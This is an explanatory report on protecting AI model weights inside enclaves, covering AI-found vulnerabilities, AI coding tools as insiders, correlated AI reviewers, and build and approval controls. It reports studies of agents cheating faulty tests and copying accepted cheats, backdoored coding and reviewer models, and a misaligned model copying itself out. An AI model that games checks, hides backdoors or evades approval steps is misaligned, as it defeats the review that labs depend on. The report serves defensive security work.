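A model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The model also wrote working attacks, including one that chained four browser vulnerabilities. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the model turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, and Anthropic gave only about 50 organizations access to it.

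Intel was one of them. In *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing*, Manoharan (2026), who heads security research at Intel, announced that the company would use the model to scan its drivers and firmware, and warned that the same capabilities "will inevitably reach adversaries". Intel has good reason to stress the benefits for defenders, which makes its warning about attackers more credible.

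Defenders are also much slower at fixing flaws than at finding them. Tom's Hardware reported that fewer than 1% of the potential bugs Mythos Preview had found were fully patched when Anthropic announced the model. That early count must have included many recent discoveries, but firmware is slow to fix even in good conditions. Google reviewed TDX in the second and third quarters of 2025. Intel issued fixes between September and December, and the companies waited until February 2026 to publish because cloud providers needed months to test and install the fixes. Anthropic expects that the EDK II fix could take months to reach machines. In the meantime, anyone with a comparable model may find the same flaw, as Anthropic did about four months after Google.

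Whether AI review helps attackers or defenders more depends on the code. The lab has a clear advantage with the weight server's own program, because it can run the best available model on the private source code before any outsider sees it. If the model finds a flaw, the lab can build a new image, approve its measurement and remove the old one within days.

The lab has to wait for Intel and the cloud provider to update the TDX module, while attackers can study source code that Intel has made public. Attestation helps because it includes the security version of the TDX firmware, so a key service can refuse to send the key to a machine with outdated firmware. However, Swidowski and colleagues point out that a running virtual machine receives no signal when the firmware beneath it has changed and it should request a new attestation. A lab that checks only at start-up could therefore leave the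 weights for a long time on a machine whose firmware has a known flaw.

Over several years, AI review could make a small enclave program safer than any comparable program has been. Each accidental flaw that a model finds is one fewer for attackers to exploit, and a program that rarely changes acquires few new ones. A clean review would still not be a proof, since only formal verification can provide one. The benefit is smaller for code that keeps growing, such as the TDX module. Swidowski and colleagues recommend that Intel let operators switch off features they don't use, in a way that attestation can confirm. The worst flaw they found was in live migration, a feature that Google's customers weren't using.

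## Whether AI-written code changes the insider threat

Even with better review, some people can still change the weight server's code. Security teams worried about such insiders long before AI tools wrote code, and the controls they developed assume that an insider is human.

The classic insider is an employee with a name, a personnel file and legitimate access, and perhaps a motive such as money, a grievance or pressure from a foreign government. Employers run background checks to avoid giving such a person access. Separation of duties limits what one person can do, for example by stopping the author of a change from also deploying it. Two-person approval requires a second person to agree before an action goes ahead.

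### What the security standards ask for

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and set out five levels of security for model weights. The measures for the second level don't address insiders, although RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks at that level. From the third level up, at least two people must approve every update to sensitive code, and it must be impossible to bypass this with an override or by editing the files directly. The lab must also check the background of all employees, screen those with access to the weights every six months, and let no more than 20 people copy the weights.

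The fourth level adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that handles the weights. This gives several people time to see the change and block it, even if an attacker has taken over two employees' computers overnight. This level also includes the TEEs that RAND recommends.

None of these measures mentions AI coding tools, but one implicitly covers them. RAND wants any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the lab itself. That would surely include a company that provides a coding model for enclave work.

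Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) develop RAND's highest security level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March. The standard ranks every job at a lab from 1 to 5 by its access to the most important models. Everyone must fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the top two ranks also require interviews with the employee and their references. Thiergart and colleagues admit that there are limits to how well private companies can vet people, and that labs may need government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes such help, including government sponsorship of clearances and shared intelligence about insider threats.

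The draft standard classes misaligned or compromised models as "a distinct form of insider threat", but leaves specific measures against them to a later version. Some of its general measures would still help. Code must be tested and signed before it runs on the isolated systems that hold the weights, and nobody may program interactively there. Experiments written by AI can run without full human review, but only in confined environments elsewhere on the network. Labs must also screen incoming code for material designed to mislead AI reviewers.

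### XZ Utils as the human benchmark

XZ Utils is a free compression program that many Linux systems include. In 2024 a contributor using the name Jia Tan added a hidden way for an attacker to run commands on affected computers without logging in. The dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Tan sends a first, harmless change |
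| April to June 2022 | Other accounts, probably fake, press the maintainer to share control |
| 30 December 2022 | Tan can change the code directly by this date |
| 18 March 2023 | Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| 23 February 2024 | Tan adds the backdoor |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund reports it |

Tan spent 14 months earning the right to change the code and held it for nearly 14 more before abusing it. Most of the work in between was useful. As a co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). The original maintainer ran XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby and could hardly have carried out background checks. The attack took more than two years to succeed, even though the project had almost none of the standard controls.

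The backdoor was in two places that reviewers rarely read closely. Most of it was compiled code inside test data files. The build script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public source repository.

Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the XZ Utils backdoor was discovered because logins were using a lot of processor time and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. Freund traced both symptoms to XZ Utils about a month after the backdoored version was released. Nobody had found the backdoor by reviewing the code, and it had already reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux systems. It might have lasted longer inside an enclave, where an administrator can't use tracing tools. Somebody would have had to notice the symptoms while running the same software outside the enclave.

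Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the security company Socket, told Duo that this was so hard to deal with because the attacker was the person with the right to publish. A coding agent can reach a similar position without spending 14 months on it, because the lab trusts the product from the start and lets it propose changes to the weight server on the day it is installed.

### The argument in premises

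The case that AI tools change the insider threat goes roughly as follows:

1. Enclaves take away employees' direct access to the weights.
2. Whoever shapes the approved code can undo that protection.
3. AI tools shape the approved code.
4. Review does not reliably catch the flaws they introduce.
5. So more parties now have an insider's power, including companies that make models, people who contribute training data and people who register packages.

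Each of the four premises is at least partly true, but the conclusion claims too much.

Enclaves take away direct access, but not from everyone who matters. An engineer who writes the enclave's code could always have planted a flaw without any AI tool, so AI may seem to add only a second way to do it. This objection is decisive for a lab with weak controls, which shouldn't spend its time worrying about poisoned training data.

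The objection is much weaker against a lab that requires two people to approve each change. Suppose, for illustration, that ten engineers can change the enclave's code and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning disloyal in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 1%. If an honest colleague reviews every change and misses 10% of planted flaws, the chance that an engineer turns disloyal and gets a flaw through on the first attempt is only about 0.1%. An ordinary insider will therefore usually fail if the second approver reviews changes properly. Anything that weakens the second approver's review restores most of the insider's lost chance of success.

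Anyone who shapes the code can undo the protection, but shaping code doesn't mean controlling it. A stranger who poisons public training data, for example, can't see the weight server, so they are unlikely to get a working flaw into its code.

This answers the claim about strangers well, but other parties are much closer to the code. A company that sells a coding model decides how to train it. If the lab uses the model through the company's servers, the company also receives the parts of the enclave's code that the model works on. The table compares the main candidates.

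| Party | Can it aim at the weight server? | Do the usual insider controls cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who may change the code | Yes | Yes |
| Maker of the coding model | Yes, especially if it receives the code | Partly, through checks on suppliers |
| Person who prepares the lab's fine-tuning data | Yes, if they can read the code | Only if the lab treats that data as sensitive |
| Author of text that the agent reads | Sometimes | No, unless they work at the lab |
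| Contributor to public training data | Barely | No |
| Person who registers an invented package name | Barely | No |

**AI tools shape the code.** This premise is much stronger than when RAND's report came out, because AI now writes most of the new code at some leading labs. It probably holds for at least some enclave code too.

AI could also make a lab safer by letting fewer people do the same work. If four engineers with agents replaced the ten in the example, the chance of a disloyal engineer would fall from about 1% to 0.4%. The lab would then be worse off only if the agents added more than 0.6 percentage points of new risk. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to cut the number of people with access to the weights, partly because cuts would reduce productivity. Restricting who may change enclave code would have a similar effect, which agents could lessen.

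Labs may not use agents to reduce the number of engineers. They could instead keep the same ten engineers and write more code. A smaller team also has fewer people to review one another's work. The risks also differ in kind, because ten engineers are unlikely to betray the lab together, but a fault in the model can affect every change that any of them makes with it.

The premise that review does not reliably catch the flaws may well be false for the lab's own part of the weight server, if the lab assigns two experts to review it. That code is small and rarely changes, so they could read every line. The usual evidence for the premise comes from ordinary software, where reviewers are overloaded.

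The premise still holds for the sort of library that an enclave contains when it is a whole Linux virtual machine, such as XZ Utils. The attacker hid the XZ Utils backdoor outside the ordinary source code, and two experts who read every line of the lab's own program would not have seen it.

The narrower conclusion is that AI has added a few insiders rather than thousands. The maker of the coding model and the people who prepare the lab's fine-tuning data more or less count as insiders, because their legitimate positions let them influence the code. A stranger who registers a package or posts a poisoned file has no such position and only a slim chance of affecting the code. AI's ability to take the second approver's place may matter more than these added insiders.

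### Whether an AI author and an AI reviewer count as two

RAND's rule requires two people, so taken literally, it doesn't count an AI reviewer. A lab short of reviewers will still be tempted to count one, particularly if it finds more flaws than a tired engineer does. That temptation is reasonable, so the rule's wording isn't enough to settle whether an AI reviewer should count.

A second approver helps to the extent that they catch what the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *p* of flaws, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same flaws. The chance that both miss a flaw is

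*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance for independent reviewers, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation. The results for *p* = 10% are as follows.

| Correlation *ρ* | Both miss the flaw | Second reviewer misses a flaw that the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A second reviewer who misses 10% of flaws overall catches 90% of the flaws the first reviewer missed if the two reviewers' misses are independent, but only 45% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

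*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer may miss flaws written by an AI author from the same model family, because the two models have much the same architecture, training data and training goals. If the reviewer also has no separate statement of what the code should do, it can only compare the code with itself. A reviewer that catches 90% of flaws in general may do far worse on the kinds that the author model tends to write.

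### How correlated the models are

Models from different companies make similar mistakes, so choosing a reviewer from another company is only a partial remedy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more than others did. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after allowing for company and size, so two highly accurate reviewers may be more likely to miss the same flaws.

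Kohli (2026) measured the correlation directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For *k* judges with average correlation *ρ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

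*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one.

These results are a warning about code review, but they don't measure it directly. People often disagree about the questions Kohli used, so some of the "errors" may be defensible answers, although differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Kohli's judges also voted by majority. If a lab instead blocked a change whenever any reviewer objected, adding a reviewer couldn't reduce the number of flaws caught, though it could add false alarms.

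The evidence from code is thinner. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a programming problem on which 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different ways, although most of the failures had the same root cause and 11 of the programs came from a single small model. Comparing which tests two programs fail can therefore make them look more independent than they are.

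In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of AI-written work, a third of them code, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second model may simply have been a better reviewer, since two reviews by it alone did about as well as the mixed pair. Song also couldn't confirm that all the records for the first model were unedited output. If the result holds, adding a different model as a reviewer is worthwhile, although even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

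The best evidence for letting a model review its own work comes from *Broken by Default* (2026). The researchers took 89 pieces of AI-written code that a mathematical tool had proved vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to look for security flaws. The models identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable, so a model can often recognize flaws in review that it failed to avoid when writing the code. However, the experiment gives no false-alarm rate, and a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

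*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues, by contrast, that agents should replace human reviewers altogether. It concedes that a model may miss the kinds of flaw it tends to write, and proposes that several different models must all approve a change before it goes in. For accidental flaws in ordinary software, that may be better than what many companies do now.

Sabotage is harder for an AI reviewer to catch than accidental mistakes, because a saboteur can arrange for the reviewer to miss the flaws that the coding model inserts. If somebody has planted a backdoor in the coding model, a second copy used as the reviewer may have been trained to overlook the same flaw. Using another company's model as the reviewer helps, since the attacker would have to tamper with both models.

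An engineer who controls both the AI coding assistant and the AI reviewer is still acting alone, because they can choose the reviewer's instructions or rerun it until it approves. If each run had an independent 10% chance of missing a flaw, ten runs would give a 65% chance of at least one approval. The true figure would be lower because repeated runs on the same code aren't fully independent, but a human colleague would probably ask questions long before the tenth request. An AI reviewer should therefore count as a good tool for a human second reviewer. It could come closer to serving as the second reviewer itself if someone other than the author configured it and the author couldn't rerun it at will.

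### Cheating that spreads between agents

Even two different models may stop being independent once they see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

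In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw a cheat there that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model was the same in both groups, so testing agents alone would have missed most of the cheating.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a very good result for a second approver. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34%) went on to cheat. Each further attempt is another chance for the reviewer to approve a cheat by mistake. If each cheat has an independent 1 in 172 chance of approval, the chance that at least one of 100 cheats gets through is 44%.

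Agents also cheated more often after seeing a cheat accepted. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate dropped to 39%. A lab can therefore start each enclave task in a new session and keep rejected attempts out of view. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. With one cheater in a team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

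None of these experiments involved enclave code, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. Still, an agent working on the weight server could face a similar situation, in which a check keeps failing and an earlier change got round it.

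### "The assistant wrote it"

A human insider has always been able to call a planted flaw an honest mistake. In XZ Utils, for example, Tan introduced a small typo five days after adding the backdoor, which made the build process wrongly treat a Linux security feature as unavailable. On its own, the typo would have looked like carelessness. The records list the original maintainer as the committer, probably because he accepted the change without noticing the typo.

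AI tools make it easier for an engineer to pass off a deliberate flaw as an honest mistake, because they make honest flaws more common and give the engineer something else to blame. Suppose 1 in 100 missing checks in a company's code is deliberate. If AI tools triple the number of accidental ones, the deliberate share falls to about 1 in 300, and an investigator has less reason to suspect any particular engineer. Accepting an insecure suggestion is also weak evidence of malice. Oh and colleagues gave professionals a poisoned code generator, and most of them accepted its insecure code in good faith.

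Logs can help a lab catch an engineer who deliberately introduces a flaw and blames the AI tool, at least when the attempt is clumsy. If the lab records the tool's output, it can check whether the engineer added the flaw afterwards or requested the same function 15 times until a bad version appeared. The lab can also repeat the request. If the flaw never reappears in 200 attempts, that is suspicious but not conclusive, because the model may have had different files in its context when it produced the original code.

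Logs don't help when an engineer knows that the tool often makes a particular mistake and simply approves the code it writes. A lab can hold whoever submits a change responsible for it as if they had written it themselves. This encourages careful review, but no sensible employer would fire or prosecute someone for one missed check, and engineers who feared that would start hiding their mistakes.

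An insider's ability to blame a coding tool weakens deterrence, which RAND relies on when it advises labs to warn employees that they will prosecute tampering. A threat of prosecution works best when investigators can tell tampering from error. There seems to be no public case of an insider who blamed a coding tool for deliberate sabotage, but a successful one would be recorded as an ordinary bug. It is therefore better to stop the flaw at the second approval than to try to prove intent afterwards.

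### What vetting means for a model

Background checks predict a person's conduct from their past, including debts, undisclosed contacts and earlier employers, none of which a model has. Insider threat programmes also rely on colleagues to notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking information, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A coding agent may give no such warning, and it can do harm without a grievance. In the UK AISI incident, the agent that attacked an open-source project was apparently just trying to finish its task.

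In other respects a model is easier to vet than a person. A lab can give it the same task 1,000 times, in the real repository and with nobody's secrets at stake, and can record everything it does. No employee would put up with that. The weakness of such tests is that a backdoored model may behave perfectly until its trigger appears, and that some newer models often suspect they are being tested. (People also behave well in interviews.)

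The result applies only to the version the lab tested. Thiergart and colleagues would rescreen staff every 13 to 18 months, but a developer may replace its coding model several times in that period. A new version is more like a new employee than an existing one with extra training, so the lab has to keep using the tested version for enclave work until it has repeated the tests on the new one.

The lab can also vet the people behind the model. Thiergart and colleagues already want to screen outside developers of critical components, and the guidance they build on suggests looking at who owns the company. The draft doesn't extend this to the makers of coding models, but it would be natural to ask who can alter the training data, who can release a new version and who can read the code that customers send.

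An AI lab often makes the coding assistant it uses, so its newest model may write the enclave code that protects that model's own weights. Thiergart and colleagues take seriously the possibility that a misaligned model might try to copy itself out of the lab, and separation of duties would normally keep a suspected party from working on the controls meant to contain it. The lab could give the work to another company's model, but that company might then see the enclave's code. Running an open model on the lab's own machines would keep the code private, but somebody may have tampered with the model before publishing it. An older model of the lab's own avoids both problems, but it is weaker at programming and perhaps has some of the same faults as its successor.

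## Build and approval controls that do not depend on the author

Some controls on the weight server don't require the lab to trust the coding model or the engineer, because they act on the packages, the binary or the program itself. This helps because even thorough testing can miss a trigger in the model, and an engineer who has passed a background check can still plant a flaw.

### Controlling which packages reach the build

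Exact pinning uses a lock file that lists the version and a hash of the contents of every package in the build. If the registry later supplies different contents under the same name and version, the hash won't match and the build will stop. New versions have no effect until somebody changes the file. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure builds, reports that attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from the TanStack JavaScript libraries in May 2026, and that the attack spread to more than 170 packages. A build pinned to the earlier versions would not have installed the malicious ones.

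Pinning doesn't help if the package originally chosen was malicious, because the lock file will then contain the correct hash of the attacker's package. An agent can also regenerate the whole file with one command, so reviewers should treat changes to it as code changes.

A lab can keep its own store of packages, called a private mirror, and stop the build from fetching packages from anywhere else. If the assistant invents a package name, the build then fails even if an attacker has registered that name on the public registry, because nobody has imported the package into the mirror. This works only if a person decides what to import. A mirror that automatically copies whatever a build requests gives almost no protection against slopsquatting.

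The lab can also refuse any version published in, say, the past two weeks, to give other people time to find malware in it. This works better against mass campaigns, which security companies often notice quickly, than against a patient attacker. Freund reported the XZ Utils backdoor 34 days after Tan added it, so even a 30-day wait would have ended too early. Waiting also delays security fixes, so someone has to be able to grant exceptions.

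Finally, the build machine can run without a network connection. All the build's inputs must then be present at the start, and a build script that tries to download anything else will fail, whoever wrote it. Malicious code already among the inputs can still alter the result, but it can't download more code or send anything out.

These rules are much harder to apply to developers' own machines, where AI agents install close to 350 packages a month, according to an estimate by the security company Bloom reported in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026). Nobody will consider that many packages individually, so a safer default helps more there. *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8* (Rojas, 2026) describes one, in which npm no longer runs a package's installation scripts unless the user agrees. However, the malware from August didn't need such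 scripts.

### Matching the binary to the source

A reproducible build lets the person who approves a measurement check which source it came from.

1. The official build machine compiles the reviewed source and produces an image.
2. A second party builds the same source on separate machines.
3. Both compute the measurement, and the lab approves it only if the two results match.

If an agent with access to the official build machine adds something after review, the measurements will differ. The second party has to start from the reviewed source, not from a release package, because a rebuild from the XZ Utils release package would have reproduced the backdoor.

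A provenance record takes less work because nobody has to repeat the build, but the lab must trust the platform that signs the record. SLSA defines levels of assurance for such records, and in-toto is a common format for the signed statements. At SLSA's build level 2, a hosted platform produces and signs the record. At level 3, the platform must also prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing the signing key.

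Both methods provide evidence that the binary was built from the source, but not that the source is secure. If an assistant left the signature check out of the key service, the omission is in the source, so every honest builder will reproduce it and the provenance record will still be accurate. For the same reason, neither method detects source flaws that come from honest errors, poisoned models or triggered backdoors.

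### Malware with valid provenance

In the TanStack attack, the malicious packages had valid provenance records. The attacker got code into a cache that several builds shared. TanStack's genuine release build loaded that code, which then used the build's temporary identity to publish the packages. The records correctly named the repository and build process. The SLSA project says that npm's records meet only level 2 and that a level 3 platform would have blocked this attack. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but level 3 explicitly forbids one build from poisoning another's cache.

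Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes a June 2026 attack on Red Hat's npm packages. The attackers used a maintainer's compromised account to add a fake release process on temporary branches, which are side copies of the code. They published more than 30 packages with valid provenance records, and the protections on the main branch did not apply. Unit 42, a threat research group, says the attackers bypassed code review entirely. Customers who accepted only packages built from the main branch might have rejected these, but many check only that a valid provenance record exists.

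A third case that year was a flaw in npm's own publishing system. With Trusted Publishing, a maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository may publish a package, and the build uses a temporary credential instead of a stored password. npm identified the repository by name rather than by the permanent number GitHub also assigns it. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could claim the old name and publish new versions of the package. Bloom tested this on its own packages and counted more than 1,500 others that were exposed, according to Zorz.

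The flaw was somewhat narrower than that description suggests. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) quotes Bloom researcher Golan Myers as saying that npm relied on the name only until a repository had published its first version. GitHub, which owns npm, says in its changelog that unused configurations now expire after 48 hours. According to npm's documentation, the first successful publication ties a configuration to the repository's "immutable identity".

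Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced the change on 2 October. GitHub already knew about this type of weakness, since it had announced in April that the tokens new repositories use to log in to cloud services would include permanent numbers (GitHub, 2026). Myers says it is unknown whether anyone exploited the npm flaw.

A package hijacked in this way would also have had a valid provenance record naming the attacker's repository. Because the attacker had taken over the old name, a customer who compared names would have seen the name they expected.

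All three routes led to new versions of existing packages, so a lab that pinned its versions would have been exposed only when it updated. Provenance is worth checking at that point, but only to rule packages out.

The lab can apply stricter rules to its own build than npm applies to publishers it doesn't know. SLSA is drafting requirements for build machines that prove their state through hardware attestation, which would protect the build with the same technology used to protect the weight server.

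### Public logs and Private Cloud Compute

A lab could still approve a bad image in secret, perhaps for a single machine. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple makes this hard to hide on its servers that run AI models too large for an iPhone. Apple records the measurement of every production image in a public log that nobody can edit without detection, and publishes the images for researchers to inspect. The phone sends a user's data only to a server whose attestation matches an entry in the log. The phone does the job that the key service does for the weight server.

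Researchers may not be able to inspect an image until after it is in use, because Apple promises to publish it within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if it releases an update. They can then confirm which binary Apple logged and reverse-engineer it, but they can't rebuild all of it from source because, according to 9to5Mac, Apple has released only parts of the source code. The log mainly deters Apple from running a program it would not want outsiders to see.

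The log doesn't prevent mistakes. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in Private Cloud Compute's code of a type that can let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. The researcher who found it received $150,000. Such rewards are part of the design because a log is useful only if someone examines what it lists.

A lab could keep a similar log for the weight server and share it with its board or an outside auditor. The log would contain only hashes, so it wouldn't reveal any code. But a lab can't wait 90 days for an inspection, because the weights may be gone once a bad image has the key. The key service could refuse any measurement that had been in the log for less than 24 hours, the delay RAND recommends for changes to such code. If an agent approved its own image, the log would keep a permanent entry and people would have a day to notice it. Anyone who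 can edit the key service's rules could remove the delay, so changes to those rules must also be logged and delayed.

### Compilers that hide a flaw

A reproducible build doesn't help if both builders use the same compromised compiler, because both will get the same bad binary. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* described a compiler that added a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. When it compiled its own source code, it added the malicious code for both steps to the new compiler. Thompson could then delete that code from the source. Reading the source would reveal nothing, and recompiling it would not help because the old binary would put the malicious code back.

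David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler, *T*. Let *s* be the source code of the suspect compiler, *A*.

1. Compile *s* with *T*, which gives a compiler *X*.
2. Compile *s* with *X*, which gives a compiler *Y*.
3. Compare *Y* with *A*.

*X* and *A* contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But if *A* really came from *s*, they behave the same way, so both should compile *s* into the same binary. *A* should reproduce itself when it compiles *s*, so *Y*, the binary that *X* produces from *s*, should match *A* exactly. A mismatch means that *A* contains something that isn't in its source, or that the build isn't reproducible. *T* can be slow and flawed, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. A match still doesn't show that *s* is harmless.

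AI tools have made this test cheaper, though it works the same way. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported that AI agents had written, for about $20,000, a compiler that can build the Linux kernel. Writing a second compiler used to take far more work. A new compiler is unlikely to contain a backdoor hidden in an established one decades ago, unless the same attacker also compromised the model or the tools that built it.

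AI-written build scripts are a more immediate concern than AI-written compilers. A lab rarely changes its compiler, but an agent may edit build scripts during ordinary work, and IOActive found that models did especially badly at infrastructure code. A flaw in a build script is visible to anyone who reads it, unlike Thompson's compiler backdoor, but the XZ Utils attacker relied on nobody reading the script.

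### Less code to trust

The controls described so far protect the path from source to enclave. The lab can also limit what flaws in the source can do. The simplest way is to put less code in the enclave, but dividing a program by hand risks the boundary mistakes that Niu and colleagues found in real projects.

*Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM* (Nuzzo, Dodson and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automatically divides a program between an enclave and the code outside it. The developer labels the secret data, and the tool tracks everything computed from it. It places code that handles secrets in the enclave and rejects programs in which a secret could leave without explicit permission. The researchers proved that their translation preserves these rules.

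If the weight server's temporary private key is labeled correctly, the tool will reject a line of code that logs it, whether a tired engineer or a backdoored model wrote the line. In OpenSSL, a large encryption library, only 0.03% of about 426,000 low-level instructions needed a label directly, so a person could plausibly check the labels.

Programs have to release some information derived from secrets. A login program, for example, has to reveal whether the password was right. The developer marks such releases in the code, and an agent could get past the tool's refusal by marking the private key for release too. Reviewers should therefore read every mark.

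Making the enclave as small as possible can make the program cross its boundary more often. For a small password program, the smallest enclave had 635 instructions and required 53 crossings. Allowing 733 instructions cut this to one. Each crossing slows the program down and gives the host a chance to interfere, so the smallest enclave isn't automatically the safest.

### Proving that the enclave is correct

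*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) goes further and proves properties of divided programs with Isabelle, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The method compares a program that has some functions outside the enclave with a reference version that has them all inside. Roughly, the divided program passes the integrity test if an attacker can only make it do things that the reference version could also do with the same trusted inputs. A second test applies the same comparison to leaks, and a third requires the reference version to reproduce the leak and the program's actions together.

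One of Dongol's examples is a device that generates one-time passwords and stores its counter outside the protected area. The counter is encrypted and authenticated, so the host can't forge it, but the host can supply an old copy and make the device issue the same password twice. The reference version never repeats a password this way, so the design fails. A key service could have a similar flaw if it kept its list of approved measurements on an ordinary disk, because the host could restore an old list that still included a retired version.

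In all of Dongol's case studies, the tests rejected the vulnerable design and accepted the repaired one. But the method assumes that the code inside the enclave can be trusted. If a key service never checks the hardware's signature, the reference version doesn't check it either. An attacker can then do the same damage to both, so the flawed service passes. The proofs therefore cover mistakes in how a program is divided, but not a flaw that an AI tool or an insider has put in the enclave's logic. Dongol also leaves out side channels, timing and concurrency within the enclave.

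Proving that the logic is correct requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. For the key service, it could include this rule:

key released ⇒ signature valid and *m* ∈ *A*.

Such proofs have been rare because they take so much work. Dongol's formal material on the enclave programs alone comes to 9,500 lines, and it covers only a few small examples. AI models can now write long proofs of this kind, which should make such proofs practical for a program the size of the weight server. Unlike almost everything else an AI tool produces, these proofs can be used without trusting the model, because the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step.

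Even when a proof is easy to produce, it doesn't show that the specification is right. If the specification left out "signature valid", a key service that accepted forged attestations could satisfy it, and the proof would still be correct. If the same model writes the program, the specification and the proof, it may omit the signature check from all three. People should therefore write the specification, or at least read it line by line, which is realistic if it is much shorter than the program. They can also test it by deliberately removing the signature check from the program. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is missing something.

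Even a correct proof about the source leaves the compiler and the hardware to trust, so the lab would still need the build controls.

### Approving a change

A person should approve the measurement last, after the review and the second build. npm now has a small version of this rule. Maintainers can hold a release for approval, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says they can approve it only after a malware scan finishes. For the weight server, the key service's software should enforce the order, because an agent trying to finish a deployment might skip a step that exists only in a written policy.

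Some projects also label AI-written changes. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to name the AI tool they used, and only a person may sign off on the change. A label does little to warn reviewers at a company where AI writes most of the code, and an insider can leave it off. Labels are more useful if a model is later found to have a backdoor. The lab can then find every change the model wrote, provided that the tool adds the label automatically and the label gives the exact model version.

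Using different models to write and review code also helps somewhat, as Song's experiment suggests, but it doesn't replace human approval.

Official advice mostly extends existing practice. In October 2024 the French and German cybersecurity agencies told companies to have developers check generated code and to expand quality assurance as AI increased their output. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and its partners published advice on the data used to train AI systems, including signing it and tracking where it came from. These measures would make it harder for an insider to poison a lab's fine-tuning data unnoticed. Neither document reports measurements of how much its advice helps.

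The table groups honest errors, poisoned models and triggered backdoors together because all three leave a flaw in the source, and these controls work the same way whatever the cause.

| Control | Invented dependency | Honest error, poisoned model or triggered backdoor | Hijacked or overreaching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning | Stops later substitutions, not a bad first choice | No effect | Stops silent package changes, unless the agent can edit the lock file |
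| Private mirror | Stops it if a person approves each import | No effect | Limits which packages the agent can add |
| Waiting period | Helps if somebody finds the malware in time | No effect | Little effect |
| Build without a network | Stops packages that nobody supplied in advance | No effect | Stops downloads during the build |
| Reproducible build | No effect | No effect | Reveals changes made after review |
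| Provenance record | Little effect | No effect | Can reveal a build from the wrong source |
| Log of measurements | No effect | No effect | Reveals a secret approval |
| Diverse double-compiling | No effect | No effect | Reveals a compiler that doesn't match its source |
| Automatic partitioning | Limits leaks if the tool also processes the package | Stops leaks that break the labels | Same, unless the agent can change the labels |
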